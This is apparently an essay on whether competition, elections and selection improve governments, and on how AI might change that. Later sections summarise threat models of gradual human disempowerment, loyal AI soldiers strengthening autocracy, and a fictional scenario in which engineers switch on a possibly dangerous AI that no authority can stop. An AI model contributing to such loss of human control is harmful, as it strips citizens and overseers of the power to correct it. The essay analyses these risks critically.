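The violent elimination of states almost stopped after 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in the mid-1970s, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition reversed this within seven months. Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Nuclear weapons probably helped too. Dan Altman found in 2020 that governments had continued to seize small pieces of territory, even as attempts to conquer whole countries became rare. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was such an attempt, so the norm does not restrain every great power.

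The norm all but guarantees a weak state's survival. Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg argued in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (1982) that some governments controlled little of their territory but lasted because other states kept recognizing them. In Somalia, recognition favoured the less capable of two governments. Somalia had no effective central government for most of the two decades after 1991, yet it remained a member of the United Nations. Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in 1991 and has since run its own administration and held elections, with almost no international recognition.

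Conquest killed enormous numbers of people and often replaced a government with a worse one. States now seldom take over their weak neighbours, so any prediction that weak states will disappear has to identify another cause. A badly run state can still lose investment and skilled workers to other countries, but these losses are more likely to weaken its government further than to bring in a better one.

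### How long group extinction takes to spread a trait

Even frequent conquest would probably improve governments slowly. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how fast this process works, using anthropologists' records from New Guinea, where people lived in small clans that often fought one another.

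According to the complexity scientist Peter Turchin in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, about 35% of men among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented peoples in New Guinea, died of war-related causes, and 18% of clans became extinct in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the extinction rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* describes the same study but gives a lower figure of 10%. Clans usually became extinct when they lost a war and their members scattered to live with relatives elsewhere, so most of the people survived.

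Soltis and colleagues concluded that the extinction of groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single useful trait. A simple calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose that clans with the trait never die, that a share e of the others dies in each generation, and that offshoots of the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the trait to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. For the trait to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, this ratio has to grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, so

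generations needed = ln 81 / −ln(1 − e)

At 16.7% this gives 24 generations, or 600 years. The same formula works for yearly death rates, so the table also includes its results for states and public agencies.

| Population | Death rate of those without the trait | Time to spread from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| New Guinea clans, Turchin's median | 16.7% per generation | 600 years |
| New Guinea clans, lower figure | 10% per generation | about 1,040 years |
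| Turchin's median, if the trait only halves the death rate | 16.7% per generation | about 1,150 years |
| States since 1816 | 0.5% a year | about 880 years |
| New US agencies | 3.6% a year | about 120 years |

These times understate how long selection would take, because every row but the third assumes that organizations with the trait never die. Selection is faster when the trait starts out more common. If half of all states were competent and never died, and the rest died at a rate of 0.5% a year, the competent share would reach three-quarters after about 220 years.

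Turchin's essay also explains why so much fighting in New Guinea had so little effect on larger groups. He believes that war was the main force behind the rise of large states, and readers had raised New Guinea as a counterexample because it had intense warfare, very old agriculture and no states. He answers that clans fought mostly within their own language group, so clans often died out but whole language groups rarely did, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Mountains and dense forest kept the fighting local. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, one people after another spread across thousands of kilometres and displaced existing languages. Intense conflict at one level can therefore occur with almost no selection at the level above. For example, ministries may fight bitterly over a budget without putting any pressure on their country to be better governed than its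 neighbours.

### Copying without conquest

*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* distinguishes conquest from two milder processes, in which people copy what works in successful groups or move to join them. Traits can spread much faster through these processes than through conquest. For example, many countries have copied central banks and food-safety rules within a few decades.

However, Richerson and Boyd argue that institutions usually spread more slowly than technologies because foreign institutions are often complicated, hard to observe and incompatible with what a country already has, and because a government can't easily try them on a small scale. China began replacing aristocratic officials with a bureaucracy based on merit about 2,200 years ago and largely completed the change about 1,400 years ago. Merit-based bureaucracy became widespread elsewhere only in the modern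 era, and many countries still run it badly.

Some institutions also work only if everyone adopts them together. Richerson and Boyd mention a US university where many people agreed that adopting a four-term calendar thirty years earlier had been a mistake. The university still voted against going back to semesters, because many faculty who preferred semesters feared the burden of switching.

Military threats can overcome some of this resistance. Richerson and Boyd note that China, Japan and India kept or regained their independence from Western powers while borrowing many Western techniques and forms of organization. Those governments had seen what happened to others, so war could change them without destroying them. Such adaptation under threat may be the best argument for rivalry between states.

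Richerson and Boyd think that competition favours better-organized societies over the very long run. They describe a ratchet in which more productive and better-coordinated societies push out or absorb others, and when one of them collapses, its knowledge survives elsewhere. But the process is slow. The first states appeared about 6,000 years after people in south-western Asia began farming. The ratchet also favours complexity and the capacity to compete, and a harsh empire may have plenty of both.

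### Elections replace leaders quickly

Elections can replace governments much faster. Voters can remove a national government every four or five years, without violence and with a rival ready to take over. Suppose, for illustration, that half of governments are competent, both among those in office at the start and among possible replacements. A competent government has a 70% chance of a good term and an incompetent one a 40% chance. Voters keep any government that has had a good term and otherwise choose a new one at random. The competent share then rises to 57.5% after one election and about 64% after three, and levels off at two-thirds. Three elections take little more than a decade, so elections could make governments more competent in that time than closing agencies could in several generations.

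The improvement depends on how closely results follow competence. If competent governments have a 60% chance of a good term and others have a 50% chance, the competent share levels off at only 56%.

Elections also choose leaders, but organizations that outlast those leaders do most of a government's work. A new US president fills about 4,000 posts in a federal government with more than two million civilian employees. The new leaders may close a few of their predecessors' agencies, usually for political reasons, but they inherit the rest, along with the same statutes, computers and hiring rules. A brilliant health minister may need years to repair a poor health department, and the next election may come before the work is finished.

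### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared votes for US presidents' parties with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. This gives presidents an electoral reason to favor relief, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

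Voters may be unaware of the preparedness spending rather than short-sighted, since nobody sees the damage that a levee prevented. Politicians would face the same incentive either way.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are more pessimistic, arguing in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters punish leaders for bad luck. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in July 1916, which killed four people. They estimated that the attacks lowered President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also found that incumbents lose votes after droughts and floods, and estimated that Al Gore lost 2.8 million votes in 2000 because of unusually wet or dry weather.

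Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reassessed the shark result in 2018. They looked at fatal shark attacks across many presidential elections and found little sign of an effect. They also showed that the New Jersey estimate depended on choices such as which counties to compare. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis, but I wouldn't put much weight on the shark result. The evidence on droughts and floods covers many more elections.

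Even if bad weather does affect elections, voters are not necessarily foolish. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg point out that a disaster can reveal how good a leader is, much as an epidemic can expose a weak health department. Rational voters might therefore remove more incumbents after hurricanes without blaming them for the storms.

John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found more direct evidence that voters are discerning in *Make It Rain?* (2011). US voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded much more strongly to what the officials did about it. When a governor asked for federal disaster aid and the president refused, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

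Voters can also use performance information gathered by others. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazilian towns that the federal government had chosen by lottery for audits. Where auditors reported more corruption before an election, mayors were less likely to be re-elected, particularly if the town had a local radio station to spread the news. But in a later set of coordinated experiments in several developing countries, giving voters information about politicians' performance had, on average, no clear effect on how they voted.

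These studies suggest that voters judge leaders by what they can see, and that they see the response to a crisis much more clearly than the work of preventing one. Elections may therefore reward leaders who handle familiar emergencies well much more than leaders who prepare for an emergency that has never happened.

### How bad governments stay in place

*Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show that a bad government can last even if everyone knows exactly who is competent. In the model, a government is a small group drawn from the population. Its competence benefits everyone, and its members also enjoy the rewards of office. A majority of the population can replace it, but in some political systems a certain number of its current members must also agree. Everyone considers where a change will eventually lead.

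The most competent government always takes over if no incumbent has to agree to the change, but if even one does, less competent governments can last forever, including the worst.

An example with nine people, A to I, shows why. A has a skill of 9, B has 8, and so on down to I, who has 1. A government has three members, and its competence is the sum of their skills. The best government is A, B and C, with a competence of 24, and the worst is G, H and I, with 6. Nobody will give up a place in government to make the government more competent.

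Suppose at least one incumbent has to agree to any change, and that G, H and I are in power. None of them will agree to hand over to A, B and C. H and I would also refuse to let A replace G, even though this would double the government's competence to 12 and let them keep their posts at first. They foresee that once A was in office, A's agreement alone would be enough to replace them with B and C. They would refuse any other able newcomer for the same reason, because D, for instance, could later bring in E and F. So the worst government stays, although two of its three members would accept a better colleague if they could be sure of keeping their own jobs.

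Now suppose two incumbents have to agree to a change of government. A can no longer remove both H and I without the support of one of them, so they can safely let A in. The stronger veto makes this government better but makes others worse. For example, a government of A, D and E could previously give way to the best one because A's agreement was enough. Now D or E would also have to agree, and would lose office by doing so.

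| Government at the start | Its total skill | Final skill if no incumbent must agree | If one must agree | If two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, E | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| D, E, F | 15 | 24 | 15 | 20 |
| G, H, I | 6 | 24 | 6 | 12 |

While conditions stay the same, reducing veto power is certain to produce a better government only if the system removes the veto completely. No real democracy does that, since party leaders influence who may stand for office, and in some countries politicians draw the boundaries of their own districts.

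The example also shows that bad governments stay in place when competence is common knowledge because incumbents block even small improvements. Nobody can promise them that further changes won't follow. Guaranteeing incumbents a post or pension might therefore do more to get a reform accepted than another report proving that it is needed.

### When the skills a government needs change

More open systems have a clearer advantage when conditions change. Acemoglu and colleagues found that greater democracy is more valuable when there are shocks, because shocks can change who is competent. A government that excelled at running a war may be poor at running a peacetime economy, and a more open system can replace it sooner.

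The nine-person example illustrates how large the difference could be. Suppose a shock reshuffles everyone's skills at random, so the three incumbents are no more likely than anyone else to be good at the job. If a change needs the agreement of one incumbent, the best government takes over whenever at least one of the three is now among the three most skilled people. If it needs the agreement of two, at least two of the incumbents must be in that top three.

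| Incumbents who must agree | Chance that the best government follows the shock | Average total skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24 |
| One | 76% | 21.8 |
| Two | 23% | 18.5 |
| All three | 1% | 15 |

If conditions stay fixed, a government chosen for its skill could stay in power for a long time in a closed system without doing harm. After a shock that changes the skills a government needs, each additional veto lowers its average skill. Boerner, in *Which Form of Government Is Best?*, quotes Egorov saying that this advantage of democracies was "not what we expected when we started".

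In the model, a dictatorship with a permanent ruler, such as a monarchy, may adapt better than a junta, whose members share power. A secure monarch can appoint a skilled minister without fearing being overthrown, while each member of a junta has to worry that a newcomer will change the balance of power among them.

This is the best theoretical support I know of for the idea that rapid change favours certain political systems, but it only partly supports the hopeful argument. A shock improves a closed government only when it happens to make one of the existing members right for the job. The advantage comes from openness, which has to be in place before the shock. The model also assumes that people can tell who is competent in the new conditions. When few voters understand a technology, the electorate may instead choose the candidate who was good at the old job, or the one who sounds most confident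 about the new one.

### Could AI revive competition between states?

AI might restore some of the military pressure that has weakened since 1945. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. A country that far behind might have to accept its rival's demands, even if it remained formally independent.

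Rivals might not let anyone get that far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a competitor's AI projects before the competitor could dominate them, and that this threat could deter states from seeking dominance. If so, AI would resemble nuclear weapons, which make great powers cautious and help even badly governed ones survive.

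Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, expect governments to diverge. They start with an example that Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have used. The Black Death killed 30% to 50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made labour scarce and pushed up wages. In Eastern Europe, lords used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger. Western lords did not, and feudalism weakened. The plague widened a modest difference between the two regions, and nothing forced the East to abandon the worse arrangement quickly.

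Nagar and Eaves think AI could have a similar effect, partly because access to it is unequal. The United States and China have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while 2.2 billion people have no internet access. Governments also disagree about what AI is, much more than they did about COVID-19. The United Arab Emirates saw AI as a way to industrialize and appointed the first AI minister, while Britain worried about large-scale harm and set up its AI Security Institute. Older laws also matter. A 2024 study found that US social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringements but left up those reported as privacy violations, because American law gave them a reason to act only on the copyright reports.

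Nagar and Eaves expect the gap between countries to be largest if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few of them. If it advances slowly and spreads widely, governments will have time to learn from whoever handles it best. Rapid AI progress therefore widens the differences that selection acts on, but also makes it harder for governments to copy one another. Nagar and Eaves do not predict that governments that fall behind will disappear. Because conquest is so rare, these governments are more likely to stay in power while their citizens go without the benefits of AI and remain exposed to its harms.

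If competition between states became deadly again, it might not favour the best-governed states. A country's position in AI depends heavily on its wealth, electricity and access to advanced chips, so a small, honest and capable government could lose to a large, clumsy one that happens to control the chip supply. In the Second World War, the size of armies and industries similarly outweighed skill.

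AI could also remove rulers' need to bargain with their subjects. In Tilly's account, rulers needed taxes and soldiers, and the bargains they made to get them helped some subjects gain parliaments and rights. Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states may stop needing their citizens' work once AI can replace it, and so lose a strong reason to serve them. In a contest between such states, a government that spent its revenue on data centres and autonomous weapons could outlast one that spent it on schools and hospitals.

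## What takes over when governments fall behind

The hopeful argument's fourth premise is that the organizations that take over from weak institutions are more competent, and stay so. The evidence from earlier closures is mixed. Britain's replacement agencies performed no better than the ones ministers had closed, while the charter schools that opened in Texas were much better than those that shut. In both cases a government set up or licensed the replacements. If governments fall behind AI, private organizations may take over some of their work without anyone choosing them to. Or governments may use AI to catch up, and change their relationship with citizens in the process.

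### Private rule-making bodies

Companies and campaign groups have founded many organizations that write rules for businesses across borders. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, certifies timber from forests that meet its standards. In *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, Abbott, Green and Keohane use organizational ecology to explain why such bodies multiplied while governments founded fewer international organizations. The final version is *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (2016).

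Private bodies of this kind barely existed in 1985. By the early 2010s, several overlapping lists each contained 60 to 75 cross-border climate initiatives. Most were private or partly private, and almost all had been founded since 2000. Meanwhile, the founding of intergovernmental organizations fell by about 20% in the early years of the century.

Abbott and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how much harder it is to found an intergovernmental organization than a private one. Many governments have to agree on an intergovernmental organization's powers, voting rules and budget, and the same 193 states have to staff and fund all such organizations. Existing ones also expand to fill their mandates, which leaves little room for new ones. By contrast, a few campaigners or companies can found a private body quickly and move it to an unoccupied field if rivals appear. Abbott and colleagues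 call intergovernmental organizations "slow-but-stable" and private bodies "rapid-but-fragile", and expect changing conditions to favour the private bodies.

In climate finance, private groups moved faster than governments. Governments voted in 2001 to create a fund to help poor countries adapt to climate change. It approved its first project in 2010 and had paid out only $92 million by May 2014. Environmental groups and investors founded the Climate Bond Initiative in 2010, and it published a prototype standard for private climate bonds a year later. But writing a voluntary standard is much easier than dividing public money between countries. The Green Climate Fund, which governments proposed in 2009, still had no pledges when Abbott and colleagues were writing in 2014. Governments then pledged about $10 billion, which no private standard-setter could have raised.

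Abbott and colleagues measured founding and adoption, which are signs of fitness rather than competence. Their best evidence of competence is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private method for counting a company's emissions. The UN's environment programme was developing a similar tool, but it never caught on. By 2012, 81% of the world's 500 largest companies reported their emissions using standards based on the Protocol. The Protocol clearly met a need, though a company can count its emissions accurately without cutting them.

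Private carbon credits have a worse record. In 2023, Thales West and colleagues examined 26 forest projects in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Verra, which runs the largest private standard for such credits, disputed their methods. The UN's public credit scheme was not obviously better. Martin Cames and colleagues reported to the European Commission in 2016 that 85% of the projects they analysed under that scheme were unlikely to have delivered the extra reductions they claimed. According to Abbott and colleagues, about 80% of private credit standards recognized the UN scheme's rules, so they may have inherited some of its weaknesses.

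Two private factory safety schemes show how much depends on whether someone outside the industry can enforce the rules. In 2012 a fire at a garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after an auditor had certified the factory under a private labour standard that no one outside the industry had the power to enforce. The following year a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh, killing more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed a safety agreement that set up independent inspections, let unions take brands to binding arbitration, and required brands to drop factories that refused to make repairs. By 2019 factories covered by the agreement had fixed about 90% of the hazards that the first inspections found.

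Some of the pressure on private bodies also comes from governments. When Britain decided that a business-backed forestry scheme was too opaque to count in public purchasing, the scheme changed how it governed itself. Most of these bodies filled gaps alongside public institutions that kept operating, so their growth provides little evidence of how private organizations would perform without those institutions.

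### Hammond's forecast

Samuel Hammond expects private organizations to go much further. The second part of his *AI and Leviathan*, for the Foundation for American Innovation, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist, which is that doing work in-house is often cheaper when contracts are hard to negotiate and monitor. Hammond thinks governments grew for similar reasons and gives pollution as one example.

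Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of 1,000 residents $50 a year, and a filter would cost $20,000 a year. The residents would gain $30,000 by paying for the filter themselves. But if negotiating costs each of them $40, the total of $40,000 exceeds that gain, and a pollution tax is the better solution. If AI agents cut the cost of negotiating to $5 each, the residents can manage without the tax. Each resident would still prefer to let the others pay, however, and cheap negotiation alone does not prevent that.

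Cheaper monitoring can also make governments larger. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and the telegraph helped the US federal bureaucracy grow in the nineteenth century because politicians could keep track of distant officials. Falling transaction costs alone therefore don't support his forecast. He adds that AI spreads faster through private companies than through government, and that constitutional rights bar liberal governments from some kinds of monitoring that companies can use freely. Authoritarian governments have no such limits, and AI could make them stronger.

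In the third part, also written for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond gives what he calls informed speculation about what would happen if the US government changed little or not at all. Most of the dates he predicts are still ahead, but some of the predictions can already be checked.

| Period | Hammond's prediction | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–27 | The news media and Hollywood lead the fight against AI | Largely right: The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025 |
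| 2024–27 | AI produces the vast majority of online content | Partly right: about half of new web articles in 2025 |
| 2028–31 | Washington regulates frontier AI and requires safety evaluations | Partly right, and early: the White House has told developers to hire outside auditors, but Congress has passed no frontier AI law |
| 2032–35 | The tax service can audit far fewer returns | The service lost a quarter of its staff in early 2025, through deliberate cuts |
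| 2032–35 | Private sensors and satellites make the National Weather Service much less valuable | The government cut more than 500 of its staff in 2025, then allowed it to hire about 450 |
| 2036–39 | Government depends on private companies for major technical projects | Already true of frontier AI |

The estimate for web articles is rough because it comes from Graphite, a marketing firm, and depends on software that detects AI writing. Hammond also expected AI that matches people on most tasks to be possible by 2029, which is within the range of current forecasts.

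He has been more accurate about technology than about why institutions weaken. The federal agencies that have shrunk did so because politicians chose to cut them, not because they had lost users to private rivals. The partial rebuilding of the weather service suggests that people still wanted a public one. He may still be right that AI will overload institutions. In Forethought's February 2026 interview *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?*, he discussed how AI could flood courts and regulators with more cases than they can handle.

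Governments may also resist their private suppliers. Brad Littlejohn's *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* describes a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing, while the department insisted that it alone could decide on any lawful use. Littlejohn calls the government's response attempted "corporate murder". The department depended on a private company for an important capability, as Hammond predicted, but it still resisted the company's terms.

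*AI as Social Technology*, by Farrell and Shalizi, argues that sweeping accounts of AI dissolving old institutions are more likely to mislead clever readers than to guide public action. Hammond gives dates for his, so readers can at least check it.

### Who gains when people leave

In the later decades of Hammond's scenario, people who can afford it buy schooling, policing and dispute resolution from private communities. He lists real advantages of private providers: they compete, have reputations to protect and sign explicit contracts. He also notes that they can exclude people and do not have to respect rights as governments do. A gated town may therefore be well run for its residents while people outside have worse protection than before.

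The public service left behind may also get worse. The economist Albert Hirschman described how this happened to Nigeria's railways in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The customers who might have complained loudest switched to trucks. Without their complaints, and with public money to count on, the railways had little reason to improve. A school or court system could decline in the same way.

Hammond's forecast ends in about 2045. By then, countries have become police states or monarchies, failed states, or open societies with capable digital governments. Only the last of these three outcomes clearly fits the hopeful argument. In a private city in California, engineers have just trained an AI system far more powerful than any before it. They want to turn it on even though they know it may be dangerous, and no authority is left that could stop them.

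The story is fiction, but its reasoning is sound. Private providers take over the government services that customers will pay for, such as safe streets and quick arbitration. Preventing a reckless experiment protects everyone, including people who pay nothing, so no single customer has much reason to pay for that protection. A country could therefore replace most of its government with better-run private services and lose its ability to control dangerous AI.

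### Two ways for a free society to fail

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) discuss both this danger and its opposite in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They use a framework from Acemoglu and Robinson, who describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state too weak to protect people and one too strong for them to resist. Bullock and colleagues call these two failures the "absent Leviathan" and the "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

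The state becomes absent if public agencies adopt advanced AI more slowly than individuals and companies do. They could use it to design tax arrangements that no inspector can follow, create false identities or organize unrest. Even lawful activity could overwhelm regulators if billions of AI agents were making deals for their users.

The state becomes despotic if it gains the same abilities without new limits. Bullock and colleagues give a small example of how cheap monitoring changes the effect of laws. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police usually ignore it. Legislators wrote many laws expecting this leniency, and would have written them differently if they had expected every breach to lead to a fine. AI could also let a handful of people run an agency that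 now needs thousands of officials, any of whom might question an unlawful order.

A despotic government could easily be more efficient than the one it replaced, and would look like an improvement if judged only by processing times and detected fraud. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, human oversight of AI officials, and small trials of new institutions. But guarding against either despotism or a weak state can make the other more likely. For example, encryption that shields dissidents also shields tax evaders. Bullock and colleagues give no probabilities for either outcome, and a country could suffer both, with close surveillance of its citizens and poor control over its largest companies.

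### More effective and less responsive

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition could push governments to become more efficient but less responsive to their citizens, even if no one seizes power and every AI system follows its instructions.

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
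2. AI becomes able to do most of this work, often better and more cheaply.
3. Governments and companies that keep relying on people fall behind rivals that don't.
4. A government that needs its citizens less also loses less by neglecting them, and strikes, protests and refusals to obey lose their force.
5. Companies and culture come to rely less on people at the same time, so they cannot be counted on to correct the government.

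The result might look like excellent government for a while. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, where people still vote but elections have little effect on what the government does.

An invented example shows how AI could change which governments competition favours. Government A spends 40% of its revenue on schools and health and 60% on machines, while government B spends 20% and 80%. While people do most of the work, each percentage point of revenue spent on schools and health adds 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth, and each point spent on machines adds 0.05. A then grows at 7% a year and B at 6%, so if their economies start at the same size, A's is about a third larger after 30 years. Suppose AI lowers the return on schools and health to 0.02 and raises the return on machines to 0.1. A now grows at 6.8% and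 B at 8.4%, and after 30 years B's economy is 56% larger. Competition now favours the government that invests less in its citizens, even though neither government has changed its priorities.

Kulveit and colleagues support the fourth step with the example of oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their people much and often give them little say in government. The evidence is disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a much longer period and found in 2011 that it does not generally do so. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions already in place can survive a government's growing financial independence.

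Pensioners are another reason for doubt, because they do little paid work and fight in no wars, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the government doesn't need. But votes count only while officials, police and soldiers would refuse to serve a leader who ignored an election. If AI systems that obey any order replace them, voters lose that protection. Who controls AI in the security forces may therefore matter more than who pays the taxes.

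The third step is weaker for governments than for companies. A company that falls behind can go bankrupt, but states now rarely conquer weaker ones, so a country that staffs its public services with people instead of AI could lag for decades and survive. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the fear of falling behind is enough to drive adoption, since leaders may hand work to AI because a rival has done so, even if no state has disappeared for lagging. They also cite research by MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory".

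Goldstein and Salib make a broader objection in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). Karl Marx correctly identified forces in early industrial economies that held down wages and concentrated power, and he predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib say nobody could have predicted these responses in detail, because markets and elections produce solutions along the way. On this view, today's lack of a plan against gradual disempowerment is weak evidence that none will emerge.

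The comparison is less reassuring if workers won those reforms because employers and armies needed them. Bullock and colleagues cite research arguing that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest easier to organize and harder to suppress. AI could remove that source of power. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical updating since, for instance, AI voters that anyone can copy could break an election. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, an interview about their work, they discuss how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler would no longer need a coalition of human supporters.

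Existing checks and balances, in which governments restrain companies and public opinion restrains governments, may not hold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway both legislation and public attitudes. Some remedies also create a new problem. If a government taxes AI companies to support people without work, those people come to depend on the government, which gains power over them. Qureshi also quotes Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, who is concerned that checks that evolved over centuries to work at human speed may not work at AI speed.

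People can still influence how governments use AI. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that about 20% of US state legislative staff were using AI and another 40% were considering it. Staff who use it mainly to write what party leaders or lobbyists want give away their own power, but they could also use it to develop and argue for their own positions.

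I find the argument convincing about incentives but much less convincing as a forecast, because nobody has measured how much governments' treatment of citizens depends on needing them. Still, it describes a way the fourth premise could fail that ordinary performance figures would not show. An institution that works faster but ignores its citizens has become less competent if its public purpose includes serving them.

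### Would more competent government be better?

Robin Hanson questions the hopeful argument's assumption that more competent government is desirable. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* (Overcoming Bias), he suggests that governments used to run only a small part of life because they were bad at running more. Competition between families, firms and communities decided the rest, which helped cultures stay well adapted. If governments become more capable, people will probably give them more to do. Competition will then shrink, leaving less to correct a culture heading in a bad direction.

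Hanson has a personal reason to take this seriously, since he invented futarchy, a system in which voters choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He hopes it will prove far more competent than present governments and could even reverse cultural drift, but he admits that most societies might use it for other purposes. Capable governments would do much better or much worse than today's, depending on whether their goals were good or bad.

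China's one-child policy shows that administrative skill can help a government sustain a harmful policy. The government enforced strict limits on births for about 35 years before ending the policy in 2015 as the population aged. A weaker state could hardly have enforced such limits so thoroughly or for so long.

Hanson's claim that more competent government means less competition is weaker. Competition often depends on a capable state to enforce contracts, break up monopolies or, as with the Texas charter schools, set a common test. A more competent government could create more of this competition if that were among its goals.

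Hanson expects the wider gap between societies to be useful in the long run, after a possibly painful transition, because the better-adapted ones would prevail. That requires many separate societies, but he also thinks better methods of governing could lead to larger alliances or even a world government. If a world government chose the wrong goals, there would be no rival to replace it.

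## Improvement without replacement

Governments can also become more competent while their institutions stay in place. Agencies learn from experience, reform their procedures and adopt new tools. Every agency can improve this way at once, whereas selection works only through the few that close or shrink in a given year. There is also no wait for a successor to get its statute and staff. In the hospitals Chandra and colleagues studied, most of the rise in heart attack survival came from individual hospitals getting better at treating their own patients.

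AI could speed this up, since much of a government's work is reading, forecasting, drafting and deciding. In the discussion that followed her 2020 post, Krakovna said that in a slow takeoff, powerful but not fully general AI would offer a new way to improve institutions, though she thought it unclear how well that would work.

### Shulman's case for honest AI advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the effects of superhuman AI, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that trustworthy AI advisers could greatly improve how governments work. He expects AI to become very good at questions that people now treat as matters of judgement, such as what another state intends or what a new law will do. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thinks such advisers could have prevented or shortened.

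Governments first failed before the outbreak, by spending too little on prevention after two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused smaller epidemics. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic that costly has, say, a 2% chance of starting each year, the expected loss is $200 billion a year, so a $100 billion programme would pay for itself by halving the risk. Governments spent far less than that on prevention.

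When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play down the outbreak because bad news could end their careers. Shulman imagines AI advising both national leaders and local officials. The leaders' system would piece together scattered local reports and forecast how an uncontrolled epidemic would harm the country and the ruling party. Local officials could use theirs to learn what the country needed, and anyone who followed its advice could point to it if blamed later.

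The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed a faulty Covid test, and federal rules kept other laboratories from using their own for weeks. An AI adviser that the president trusted could have forecast how the delay would hurt his chances of re-election and recommended overruling the agency. It could also have recommended spending perhaps ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the programme that paid for vaccines before trials had finished. Politicians feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that didn't work, but they would have been embarrassed to refuse the purchase if everyone could see that a trusted AI recommended it. The adviser could also have listed each obstacle to challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, including a committee that stopped work for the weekend with a decision pending.

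His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some political questions may have no knowable answer and that many people would distrust an AI however good its record. He added that an opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political questions better than others, so better answers must be possible. He said leaders could act on an AI's advice even if the public distrusted it, because they could rely on systems that their own allies had built or audited. He also argued that sabotage helps the opposition only if voters blame the wrong party, which would be harder to bring about if even 5% of voters consulted an honest AI and voted accordingly.

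These replies address leaders' ignorance better than their motives. In September 2020, the British government's scientific advisers put a short lockdown on a list of measures to consider immediately, but the government waited until November. It then delayed its response to the Alpha variant. In a later review of *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna says people already knew that early lockdowns work much better, and attributes the second delay to political reluctance to "cancel Christmas". An AI might have forecast the political damage from waiting more convincingly, but ministers already had good advice. Shulman's AI adviser helps most when a sound policy also helps the leader, as a fast vaccine would have helped Trump.

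Shulman also describes how AI advice could make governments worse. A ruling party that scores officials for loyalty could use AI to raise their scores, and end up with leaders who believe its propaganda. The Soviet system changed course because Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top while still thinking much of it was terrible. Shulman expects AI's overall effect on public understanding to be either very good or very bad, and his best guess is very good.

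### Hall's political superintelligence

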